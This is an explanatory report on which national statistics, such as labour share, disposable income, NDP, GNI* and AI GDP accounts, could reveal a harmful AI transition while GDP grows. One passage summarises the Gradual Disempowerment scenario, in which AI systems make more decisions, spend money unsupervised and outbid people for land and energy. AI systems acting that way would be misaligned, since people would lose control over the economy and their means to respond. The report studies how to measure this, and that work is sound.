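# National statistics that could reveal a harmful AI transition while GDP grows

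## How GDP can rise while people lose

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services produced in a country in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Governments and newspapers normally use "economic growth" to mean growth in GDP. Because GDP measures production, it can grow in years when most people lose income, bargaining power or wellbeing. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause this. If machines take over much of the work that people now do for pay, output could rise quickly while most households' pay falls.

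Economists and statisticians disagree about which figures would reveal a harmful AI transition early enough to matter. Some would keep GDP and repair the national accounts around it. Others would watch workers' share of income, how income is divided among households, or workers' bargaining power. Still others want to measure people's lives more broadly, with single figures that put a money value on health and leisure, records of how people spend their time, or surveys of how satisfied they are.

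### Three sums, and what they leave out

Statisticians can calculate GDP in three ways. They can add up output, measured as each producer's sales minus its purchases from other producers. They can add up spending on final goods and services by households, governments and investing firms, plus exports minus imports. Or they can add up the incomes that production generates, mainly wages and profits.

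In an economy with one farm and one bakery, the farm sells wheat to the bakery for 20, and the bakery sells bread to households for 50. The farm adds 20 in value and the bakery adds 30. Households spend 50, which becomes income, say 30 in wages and 20 in profit. Value added, spending and income therefore each total 50. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles American GDP this way, and BEA (2026) describes the three totals as identical in principle. In practice, the spending and income totals come from different source data, so the agency publishes the gap between them as a "statistical discrepancy".

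The problem is clearest when GDP is calculated by adding up incomes. GDP would be the same 50 whether wages were 30 and profit 20, or wages were 10 and profit 40. The detailed accounts separate wages from profits, but that split doesn't show which households receive the money.

GDP also omits most unpaid work. The draft of the United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics, describes cooking, cleaning and caring for one's own family as productive, but gives two practical reasons for leaving them out. Large estimated values for housework would obscure what is happening in markets, and everyone who did housework would count as self-employed, so almost nobody could be counted as unemployed.

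Leisure has no price, so GDP rises by the same amount whether people produce more with better tools or by giving up their weekends. A free online service may earn advertising revenue, but GDP leaves out the benefit to its users. GDP also counts medical treatment without counting its effect on the patient's health. The accounts value care in government hospitals at what it costs to produce rather than at a market price, which is how BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) treats free or heavily subsidised public services. The same handbook excludes capital gains from income, because a rise in share prices is not production. A boom in AI company shares could therefore make some households much richer without appearing in their measured income.

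The people who compile these figures have long known their limits. The economist Simon Kuznets, who led the first official American estimates of national income, described them in the Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). He wrote that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". He wanted to know how income was divided among people, and he pointed out that these estimates omit the "intensity and unpleasantness of effort" that goes into earning it. He also saw that inequality affects the total itself, because the personal services that the rich buy have a higher market value in a country with a rich upper class. National income was a forerunner of GDP, and his objections apply to GDP too.

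### Output up, pay down

Suppose output rises from 100 to 110 while prices and population stay the same, and the labour share (the percentage of output or income paid to workers as wages, salaries and benefits) falls from 60 to 50 percent. For simplicity, this example counts all remaining income as profits.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 110 | up 10% |
| Labour share | 60% | 50% | down 10 points |
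| Labour income | 60 | 55 | down 8.3% |
| Profits | 40 | 55 | up 37.5% |

The country has 10 more than before, so nobody needs to lose. But workers' households will lose if they receive less than a third of the extra profit, or 5 of the 15. To keep pace with output, they would need 11 of the 15, which would bring their total to 66.

Some of the profits may reach workers, who hold shares directly or through pension funds. If their households receive a tenth of all profits, their income falls from 64 to 60.5, a loss of 3.5. They would have to own a third of all profits to break even without help from the government. A new tax of about 7 percent on all profits, paid out to these households, would also make up the loss.

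How easily a government can compensate workers for lost wages depends on how it already taxes wages and profits. Imagine a country that taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 10 percent. Output grows by a tenth, from 100 to 110, as wages fall from 60 to 55 and profits rise from 40 to 55. Tax revenue stays at 22 (18 from wages and 4 from profits before the change, 16.5 and 5.5 after), so the government has no extra money to hand out. Meanwhile, take-home pay falls from 42 to 38.5. To make up that loss for workers who own no shares, the government would have to raise its tax on profits from 10 percent to a little over 16 percent. If it had taxed profits at less than a third of the rate on wages, its revenue would have fallen.

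Some profit also never reaches the country's households. Firms keep part of it to replace worn-out equipment or to expand, and part goes abroad. BEA gives the example of a Japanese-owned car plant in the United States. All of the plant's output counts toward American GDP, but some of the income goes to people in Japan. If a country's automated factories had foreign owners, it could tax their profits, but its households would have no dividends from them to fall back on.

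Household disposable income, what households have to spend or save after taxes and government transfers, reflects most of these channels. A brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, IPSP (2026), proposes publishing it beside GDP, adjusted for benefits that governments provide in kind, such as schooling and health care. Such series already exist, but the brief finds that economists and the media use them much less than GDP per head.

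If AI made the things that workers buy about 8 percent cheaper, their 55 would buy as much as the old 60 did. Totals don't show how a loss is divided among workers. If sixty workers earned 1 each, a drop to 55 could mean that every worker takes a pay cut of about 8 percent, or that five lose all their pay and the other fifty-five keep theirs. GDP and the labour share are the same in both cases.

### Living standards, shares and power

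People who worry about growth of this kind have at least three harms in mind. The most familiar is a lower standard of living, where households can afford less or live worse than before. Another is a smaller share of output for labour, which can happen while living standards improve. If output in the example had risen to 130, a labour share of 50 percent would have given workers 65, more than they had at the start. In a recession, workers can receive a larger share of a smaller total and live worse than before.

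The remaining harm is that people lose the power to bargain with employers and to influence what the economy produces and for whom. Transfers can repair the first two harms without restoring this power. A household living on a government payment may be as well off as it was on a wage, but it can no longer threaten to stop work, and it depends on whoever sets the payment.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) centres its account of AI risk on this third harm. In the scenario it calls relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power in absolute terms but lose influence over the economy. Labour's share of income gradually falls towards zero, and people live on investments, redistribution or a basic income. Companies and consumers leave more decisions to AI systems, and a growing part of production serves those systems. Growth would be strong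 throughout, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power".

In the more extreme case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by official measures. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or producers might stop making resource-intensive goods for customers who have so little of the money. Entertainment could be nearly free at the same time, so an average price index might show little inflation even as food and housing became unaffordable.

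This argument differs from an ordinary complaint about inequality because the loser is humanity as a whole. A wealthy shareholder who has handed every investment decision to software has also lost influence, and statistics comparing wages with profits would not show it. One objection is that people who own the capital, or who can vote to tax it, can stay in charge without selling their labour. Kulveit and colleagues answer that governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that a state living off taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to. They argue from incentives, and nobody has data on an economy like the one they describe. If they are right, people would lose power before household incomes fell, and by then they would have lost much of their means to respond.

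### Britain in the Industrial Revolution

In Britain, output seems to have grown faster than pay for two generations after 1780. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, combined the standard estimates and found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by 12 percent. The name comes from Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845, just as the pause was ending. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent.

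In Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to owners of capital more than doubled from 20 percent. He explains both the pause in wages and their later rise with one mechanism. The new machines raised the demand for capital, which raised the rate of profit. Capitalists saved and invested some of those profits, and once the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, wages rose in line with productivity. The pause also depended on population growth, and it disappeared when Allen ran his model without it.

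Other historians dispute the wage series. Gregory Clark, using a different index of consumer prices, finds that real earnings rose by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf find 35 percent. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) reports both figures and corrects the growth of output per worker to 39 percent. On Clark's figures, earnings grew faster than output per worker over the period. Allen had already replied to earlier versions of Clark's work that some of the changes to the price index made it worse, and that real wages stopped rising for a time even on Clark's index. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either rival series.

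In Crafts's own revision, the growth of real earnings depends on which prices are used to adjust them. He keeps Allen's wage data but uses newer estimates of output and prices. His table implies that between 1790 and 1840 output per worker rose by about 38 percent, while the purchasing power of earnings rose by only 16 percent. Adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced instead of what workers bought, the same earnings rose by 43 percent. Cotton cloth and other manufactures had become much cheaper, and a large part of them went abroad. Employers were paying out as large a share of the value of their output as before, but the purchasing power of that pay grew more slowly than output per worker.

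The labour share depends on producers' prices, so it hardly moves in Crafts's version, from 57 percent in 1790 to 59 percent in 1840. Allen has it falling from 56 to 49 percent over the same period. Profits still gained in Crafts's version, at the expense of landowners' rents. Both accounts show purchasing power lagging, but only Allen's shows a fall in labour's share. If Crafts is right, a statistician in 1840 who watched only the labour share would have concluded that workers were keeping up.

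Averages also hid heavy losses for some workers. By Crafts's figures, the number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850, after the power loom arrived. Their weekly money wage fell from a peak of 276 pence in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830, the same as in 1770.

Crafts considers the episode a poor template for AI because productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year in the six decades after 1770. That is a fair objection to using the episode as a forecast. The episode is more useful as a warning about measurement, because whether workers appear to have fallen behind depends largely on which price index is used.

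### Three tests for a measure

A government that wants to respond during a transition cannot spend decades arguing over a price index, as historians can. To be useful to that government, a measure has to pass three tests.

The first is feasibility, meaning whether a statistical office could compile the figure with the data, staff and money it has or could realistically get. An opinion article in the Gulf Times describes many statistical agencies, especially the American ones, as in disarray, and notes that basic facts about which companies use AI, and for what, are still missing.

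Timeliness depends mainly on the publication lag, the time between the end of the period measured and the release of the figure. GDP is fairly timely. BEA publishes quarterly estimates and revises them several times as better data come in, so the early estimates are less reliable. A figure that is published promptly can still be slow to reflect important changes. The same article calls GDP at best a lagging indicator of structural change, since steam power and electricity took decades to show up in official statistics.

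The third test is resistance to manipulation, meaning how hard it is for officials, companies or survey respondents to change the number without changing the condition it measures. They have more reason to try when money depends on the result. For example, if a fall in the labour share automatically triggered a tax on profits, owners who manage their own companies would have a reason to report some of their profit as salary.

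## The case for keeping GDP and repairing the national accounts

GDP is far more practical and timely than anything that might replace it. Nearly every country compiles it to the same international rules, and the first US estimate normally comes out about a month after the quarter ends. Governments have also written GDP into law. The European Union, for example, limits its members' budget deficits to 3 percent of GDP and their public debt to 60 percent. A new index would need many years of historical data before anyone could tell an alarming movement from an ordinary one.

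GDP is the headline figure in a large set of connected tables that already contain much of what the critics ask for, including wages, profits, consumption, taxes, transfers and household disposable income. This is a better reason to keep it than convenience. In the United States, BEA publishes disposable income and consumer spending monthly. It publishes profits later, normally two to three months after the quarter ends.

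The national accounts already include series that can move in the opposite direction from GDP, and two recent divergences were visible without any new statistic. In 2022, American GDP grew by more than 2 percent while real household disposable income fell by roughly 6 percent, mainly because pandemic payments had ended and prices had jumped. In 2020, GDP fell by about 2 percent while disposable income rose by about 6 percent because of government payments.

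Disposable income is a flawed warning sign too. It is a total, so large gains for a few households can hide losses for the rest. BEA also subtracts taxes on capital gains but doesn't count the gains as income, so a boom in AI shares could lower measured disposable income.

Even some radical proposals keep GDP. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). It calls GDP "a production account, not a theory of value". It would keep GDP and the conventional income accounts as the first layer of a larger system, and add separate layers for human flourishing and for AI's contribution to it.

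### Ghost GDP

The best-known story of growth that leaves people behind is "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which Citrini (2026), a small research firm, published in an investment newsletter on 22 February 2026. Brady (2026) credits the essay to the firm's founder, James van Geelen, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. Its preface describes it as a scenario, not a prediction. Share prices dipped that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay may have been part of the reason.

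The essay is written as a memo from June 2028. Companies have replaced office workers with AI, and profits and productivity have soared. For a while, nominal GDP grew at a mid-to-high single-digit rate. Companies put their profits into more AI, the workers they laid off spent less, and firms that lost those customers cut more staff. By the memo's date, unemployment is 10.2 percent, and labour's share of GDP has fallen from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent. The essay uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy".

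Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, replied that this breaks the rules of accounting. Total output equals total spending on it, so if GDP rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. Profits also stay in the economy, because their owners can spend or reinvest them and governments can tax them. For a lasting slump, the firm argues, AI would have to spread quickly and replace almost all labour, while governments did nothing, investment opportunities ran out and computing power grew without limit.

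The reply is correct as accounting. A data centre that sells its services earns income for somebody, and one that sells nothing adds nothing to GDP, because AI services can't be stored as inventory. But the identity between output and spending holds in slumps as well as booms, so it can't show that demand will hold up. It only means that measured output can't rise while total spending falls.

The accounting identity can also hold while households are harmed. If GDP rises from 100 to 105 while household consumption falls from 70 to 60, the rest of spending must rise from 30 to 45. Heavy investment in AI could supply that increase for a time. Columbia Business School similarly objects that GDP adds household consumption and a capital-spending race together, although they have very different long-run implications. Citadel Securities itself concedes that labour's share of income could collapse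 if machines can replace nearly all workers at a stable cost, but its argument is about whether total demand would collapse as well.

Investment would be a weaker substitute for lost consumption in a country that imports its AI hardware. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without the data-centre boom. He found that the construction had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment comes from abroad and imports don't add to GDP. The effect was about 0.6 percent when he included the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend. Furman cautions that this is one model, and it leaves out any productivity gain from using AI.

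Total demand can also look healthy while the workers AI displaces do badly. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calculates that for each dollar of AI rents (the income from owning the technology), workers in exposed jobs lose 2.5 cents of pay. Spending by shareholders and higher pay for other workers add back about 2.1 cents of demand, or 86 percent of the loss. If AI rents reached a tenth of GDP, the remaining gap would be 0.036 percent of GDP, a figure meant to illustrate scale, not to estimate what has happened. On the paper's numbers, the exposed workers' loss is seven times the shortfall in total demand, so someone watching only the total would miss most of it.

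GDP could grow while the money bypasses most households, but this would show up elsewhere in the national accounts, in consumption, wages and disposable income. The narrator of Citrini's story follows the crisis through unemployment, tax receipts and labour's share, all official statistics. Nothing of the kind had happened by the middle of 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found a sharp rise in data-centre investment and in the prices of inputs such as memory chips, but only small and mixed effects on jobs.

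### Subtracting what wears out and what leaves the country

The simplest repair is to give more attention to net domestic product (NDP), which is GDP minus depreciation. Depreciation is the value that buildings, machines and software lose through wear and obsolescence, and it comes to about a sixth of American GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis already publishes NDP every quarter, so this repair would require no new statistics.

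The difference matters more for AI because its equipment ages quickly. Imagine a company that buys chips for 100 and rents them out for 30 a year. Ignoring electricity and staff, GDP rises by 30 a year. If the chips last four years, they lose 25 of their value each year, and NDP rises by only 5. If better chips make them obsolete after three years, the annual loss is 33, and NDP falls by 3 while GDP still rises by 30. The result depends on how long the chips really last, which statisticians have to assume. If they assume four years and the answer is three, even NDP will be too high. (Depreciation complicates the labour share too, because it is part of gross output but nobody's income.)

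National income also adds what residents earn abroad and subtracts what foreigners earn in the country, so it excludes the profits of a foreign-owned automated factory. This adjustment would have helped in Ireland, though not enough.

In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015, up from its earlier estimate of 7.8 percent. Consumer spending had grown by less than 5 percent. A few multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property into Irish subsidiaries, and profits on goods that contractors made abroad now counted as Irish production. Gross national income also greatly overstated growth. It excludes foreign owners' profits, but companies calculate profit after depreciation, so the depreciation on those patents stayed in the total although no Irish resident received it.

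In response, the office began publishing modified gross national income, or GNI*, in 2017. GNI* excludes the depreciation on foreign-owned intellectual property and on leased aircraft. It also excludes the undistributed profits of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland but whose shareholders are mostly abroad. In 2016, GNI* was about €190 billion, compared with a GDP of about €275 billion.

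A trained AI model is also intellectual property, and a company can move its ownership to another country with little more than paperwork. A country that hosted such a company could report very fast GDP growth with hardly any effect on its people. Ireland's experience shows that a statistical office can develop a corrected measure within about a year of discovering the problem. But Ireland's measure, GNI*, is published annually, so it gives a slower warning than GDP, and it corrects only for distortions specific to Ireland. It also does not show how the remaining income is divided between workers and owners.

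In March 2025, the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted new international rules, the 2025 System of National Accounts. Data will count as an asset, so a company that builds up a database will be investing, and countries will show AI as a separate category within software. Net domestic product (NDP) will be more prominent, and statisticians will deduct the depletion of natural resources such as oil when they calculate it. The new system also adds chapters on wellbeing and sustainability, and encourages countries to publish supplementary estimates of unpaid housework and of how income is distributed among households.

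Countries are due to switch to the new national accounts standard in 2029 or 2030. That timetable may well be realistic, since statistical offices have to find new data and recalculate decades of history. The previous standard dates from 2008, and the United States didn't adopt one of its main changes, counting research spending as investment, until 2013. But a harmful transition could be well under way by 2030. The new standard's separate category for AI will also record only how much companies invest in it, not whom it has hurt.

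### An account for the AI economy

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a working paper for the Bank of Canada, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate the size of the American AI sector from outside data rather than wait for the new standard. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, though he wrote the paper in his university role.

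They estimate spending on AI computing from electricity use, because the amount of computing a given mix of chips does rises with the power it draws. From projections of data centres' electricity use, the power rating of each type of chip and its share of the total stock, they work out how many hours each type ran. They then multiply those hours by the lowest contract price they could find for renting such a chip, holding that price constant over time. Data on chip sales provide a rough check on the estimate.

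The next step is to split the computing between training new models and inference, which means running finished models for users. Companies reveal very little about this split, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that each gets half.

They then adjust for quality, much as statistical offices do for computers. As Conversable Economist (2026) explains, the American consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. The index tracks the price of a machine with the features of a standard 2005 model, which few people in 2018 would have wanted, so buyers weren't actually paying three-quarters less for a computer.

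For inference, Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Each month they take the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests and compare its price with the month before. The price per token, a fragment of text about the size of a word, falls by about 97 percent a year. Models also write answers about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price per answer falls by 94 percent. Each year, a dollar buys about 16 times as much as it did the year before. Since spending also multiplied by about 2.4, inference output grew about 39-fold. The adjustment for training is smaller, with better methods cutting the computing needed to reach a given performance by about two-thirds a year.

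The last step produces "AI GDP". Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that trades with the human economy. The island imports electricity, labour and chips, and exports AI services. AI GDP is the island's final output minus its imports. Training counts as the island's investment in its own models. Chips also count as investment, but they are imported, so they cancel out. For 2025, AI GDP was $251 billion, made up of about $110 billion of training and $164 billion of AI services, minus $23 billion of electricity and labour.

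| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing ($ billion) | 37 | 90 | 219 |
| Growth in quality-adjusted AI output | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |
| AI GDP at current prices ($ billion) | 42 | 102 | 251 |
| AI GDP at 2023 prices ($ billion) | 42 | 1,132 | 31,213 |

The spending figures are more dependable than the growth rates above 2,000 percent, which come mostly from the price index. Korinek and McKelvey note that statistical offices treat price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year as outliers, even in fast-moving technology. If the price of inference had fallen by 30 percent a year instead of 94 percent, inference output would have grown by about 250 percent in 2024 instead of 3,798 percent. The growth rates also depend on how computing is split between training and inference. If three-quarters of it had gone to training, total AI output would have grown by about 1,540 percent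 that year instead of 2,290 percent.

The bottom row of the table values the AI output of 2025 at $31 trillion in 2023 prices, more than the whole of American GDP in 2023. People would have bought far less at those prices, so such figures are a poor guide to living standards. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that test scores may not correspond to economic value, and they don't claim that official GDP is currently wrong by a large amount. The improvement would have added at most 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, if all of it had passed into final goods and services.

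In a shorter policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) urge statistical agencies to start work on satellite accounts for AI, which are extra tables that leave the headline GDP figure unchanged. They argue that earlier technologies such as semiconductors made workers more productive, so the benefits had to come through people's work. AI may replace workers instead, and its output could then feed into GDP abruptly. A finance ministry that relies on taxing wages would want advance warning of this.

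Explosive growth on the island need not mean explosive growth in GDP. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, even though they are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do.

Kulveit and colleagues propose a related figure, an "AI share of GDP", to be published beside the labour share as a category separate from both labour and capital. The present accounts count income from an AI system as profit, just like income from a warehouse. A separate share might show when production was ceasing to depend on people. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI's share of American GDP was about 0.8 percent in 2025, up from 0.15 percent in 2023.

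*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that measures of AI use don't separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. If AI writes everybody's code, programmers may have lost control of their work, or they may be getting far more done on their own terms. Two hospitals could spend the same amount on AI even if doctors at one question its advice and doctors at the other approve whatever it recommends. The post suggests interviewing users and testing human supervisors by sending them decisions they ought to reject. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. These proposals come closer to measuring power, but no statistical office collects this kind of data, and companies would have to cooperate.

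AI's share of GDP is also a weak warning sign because it depends on prices, and AI prices are falling fast. Semiconductors' share of GDP stayed small and fairly stable through decades of enormous improvement. AI could likewise do a large part of a country's office work and still account for only a few percent of its GDP.

### Output that disappears from the figures

Falling prices can also produce the opposite of ghost GDP, where people get more and the accounts record less. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, uses the term "dark output" in *AI Dark Output* for work that AI does and the accounts miss. The economist Michael Spence, interviewed by Khanna (2026) in *Now you see it, now you don't*, thinks AI's transformation of the economy may barely show in the statistics yet widen wealth inequality.

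One of its examples is a simple will. The price fell from $400 to $150 over about thirty years, and AI can now draft one for around 50 cents. If a family uses AI instead of a lawyer, GDP loses $150 of consumption and gains about 50 cents of computing, although the family still has its will. A price index could in principle capture the fall and leave real output unchanged, but there is no standard unit of legal work, so statisticians divide lawyers' receipts by an index of lawyers' fees. Once AI drafts the cheap documents, the average fee for lawyers' remaining work may rise. The statistics would then show rising prices and falling output even though people had more legal help than ever.

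Some of the work AI does would not otherwise have been done. If a review of the research on a subject costs $2 instead of $2,000, people will commission reviews before routine meetings, and GDP will include only $2 for each. The rest of the benefit is consumer surplus, the value people get beyond the price they pay, which GDP has never counted.

Nobody knows how much output has dropped out of measured GDP. SemiAnalysis identifies tasks worth about $1.5 trillion in labour costs that current AI could substantially assist or automate, but it describes this as "exposed labor, not missing output". Most of its evidence so far shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them. Undercounting is still worth guarding against, because if jobs and measured output fell together, a government might mistake the change for an ordinary recession and wait for the jobs to come back.

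SemiAnalysis overstates the problem in another of its examples, in which a firm stops paying an outside company $10,000 for a personnel service and does the same work itself with $10 of AI. SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP falls by $9,990, but GDP doesn't change if the firm still charges its own customers the same prices. GDP adds up each firm's sales minus its purchases from other firms. The outside company's contribution falls by $10,000, the firm's rises by $9,990 because its costs have fallen, and the AI supplier adds the other $10. If the outside company spent the whole $10,000 on wages, however, workers lose that income and $9,990 of it becomes the firm's profit.

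## The case for watching the labour share

When a firm replaces an outside service with AI, the labour share can fall even if GDP stays the same. Many economists who study advanced AI treat the labour share as the main gauge because it responds directly when machines replace workers.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains the reasoning with two equations. In an industrial economy, output is Y = A·F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Companies can build machines much faster than a country can raise workers, so labour is the scarce input, and wages have risen about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution. If machines could do everything people do, the equation would become Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is AI computing and robots. An employer would then pay a worker no more than the cost of a machine that did the same job, and that cost would fall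 as companies built more machines. Output would keep growing, but most of the income would go to the machines' owners.

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so trade between people and machines will benefit both. The paper accepts this but points out that the terms of that trade can still get much worse for people. Horses kept their comparative advantage after the combustion engine arrived but lost most of their economic value.

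In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect the labour share to fall steeply once AI can do all essential work, while the share going to physical capital, including computers and robots, rises towards 100 percent. If AI remains a tool that people need to operate, the labour share in their model instead settles at a stable level. The labour share should therefore help distinguish these two futures, at least eventually.

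### How the US figure is compiled

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a quarterly labour share that goes back to 1947. It covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP, although news reports often describe it as a share of GDP or of national income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* (2017) explains what it leaves out. Statisticians estimate the output of governments, charities and households largely from what they pay their staff, which would push the labour share there towards 100 percent. Farm output is too volatile. For everyone else, the formula is:

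labour share = (employees' pay and benefits + hours worked by the self-employed × employees' average hourly pay and benefits) ÷ value added

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 52.7 percent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began. The agency had also announced record lows of 53.7 percent for the first quarter and 52.8 percent for the second. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts the share at 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000. Nearly all of the decline has come since then, as the share fell by only about 2 percentage points between 1947 and the turn of the century.

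The labour share costs little to produce because BLS calculates it from data the government already collects. It is also published fairly quickly. The first estimate for the third quarter came out on 5 November, five weeks after the quarter ended, and a revised one followed on 8 December. But the most complete payroll records take about five months to arrive. Until then, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which supplies the pay data, has to extrapolate wages from a monthly survey of employers. It also revises several years of output and pay data every autumn. These revisions have raised some recent figures and lowered others.

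| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | 54.4% (by May) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54.1% (May) | 53.7% (June) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% (September) | 53.0% or more (implied in November) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% (November) | 52.7% (December) |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that the labour share had fallen to a record low of 53.8 percent in late 2025, but by May it had raised that figure to 54.4 percent, as Sethi (2026) noted in *Productivity*. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported the first-quarter estimate of 54.1 percent as the new record low. In June, the bureau cut its estimate of hourly pay growth in late 2025 from an annual rate of 6.3 percent to 3.7 percent, which would have lowered that quarter's labour share to about 54.1 percent. In November, the bureau called 53.0 percent the lowest share on record,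 so by then it must have raised its earlier estimate of 52.8 percent for the second quarter.

Revisions of about half a point make any single quarter's record unreliable, but they are too small to cast doubt on a fall of 11 points since 2000.

The level also depends on the definition. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses the Commerce Department's measure, which is employees' pay and benefits divided by the income of the whole economy. By that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two official figures for the same quarter differ by 3 percentage points, so a comparison between countries means little unless both countries use the same definition.

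Labour shares have also fallen in many other rich countries. The economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman examined more than 50 countries and attributed about half of the decline to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary of their work. That decline began long before today's AI, and whether AI has contributed to the latest American fall is a separate question.

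### When a falling share means falling pay

Labour income is the labour share multiplied by output, so it falls when the share falls proportionally faster than output grows. If output grows by a fraction g, labour income stays the same when the share falls by a fraction g/(1 + g), which is almost the same as g for small changes.

Nonfarm business output grew by 2.6 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that growth rate, workers as a group would earn less after another year if the labour share fell by more than 1.3 percentage points, from 52.7 percent to below the break-even share of about 51.4 percent (52.7 ÷ 1.026). The break-even share for hourly pay is slightly higher, at 51.5 percent, because it depends on output per hour, which grew by 2.4 percent.

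The recent fall has been slower than that. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, shows the share falling by 1.6 percent (not percentage points) in the year to the third quarter, based on November's data. Output grew by 2.3 percent on the same data, so labour income rose by about 0.7 percent even as the share reached a record low.

By the same rule, output had to grow by 21 percent to keep labour income steady as labour's share fell from 63.9 to 52.7 percent. It has grown by almost that much since the end of 2019 alone. American workers as a group earn more than they did in 2000, but they would earn 21 percent more than they do now if their share of today's output were still 63.9 percent. In the Citrini scenario, where the share drops from 56 to 46 percent in about four years, output would have to grow by 22 percent to keep labour income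 steady.

Data revisions can change whether labour income appears to have fallen. The cost and price indexes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in September imply that the business sector's labour share fell by about 3.3 percent in the year to the second quarter while output grew by 2.5 percent, so labour income fell by a little under 1 percent. By November, after the annual update, FRED showed a fall in the nonfarm share of only 1.8 percent for the same period. With output growth of 2.5 percent, labour income would have risen. A government that acted on the September data would have been responding to a fall in labour income that no longer appeared in the updated data.

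Another problem is that the rule measures pay in the prices of what businesses produce, while workers care about the prices of what they buy. From the early 1970s to the end of the century, American pay per hour, adjusted for consumer prices, fell well behind output per hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that virtually all of that gap came from the difference between the two price indexes rather than from the labour share. Since 2000, the gap has widened by 1.1 percentage points a year, of which the labour share explains 0.6 and prices 0.5. Someone watching only the labour share would have missed about a quarter of a century of lagging pay, much as Crafts's account of the Industrial Revolution would suggest.

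In the past year, the difference between the indexes happened to favour workers. In November's data, hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent after adjusting for consumer prices, and hours worked rose by 0.2 percent, so total pay rose by about 1.2 percent after the same adjustment.

### Choices that move the figure

A self-employed shop owner's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, and nobody records the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as the average employee. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this put their estimated pay above their entire income, implying a negative return on their capital. The assumption therefore overstated the labour share in the 1980s and exaggerated its later decline. In a 2013 study that the BLS cites, Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the observed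 decline to this assumption.

Using the pay of employees in the same occupation makes much less difference. It would raise the labour share by an average of 0.27 points between 1979 and 2013, and by almost nothing at the end of that period. BLS has a more thorough method that also estimates the return on owners' capital, but its estimates are annual and take about 16 months.

The assumption could become a bigger problem if AI pushed many employees into badly paid freelance work. The formula would value each hour they worked at the average employee's pay, so the published share would be too high when the government most needed to detect a fall.

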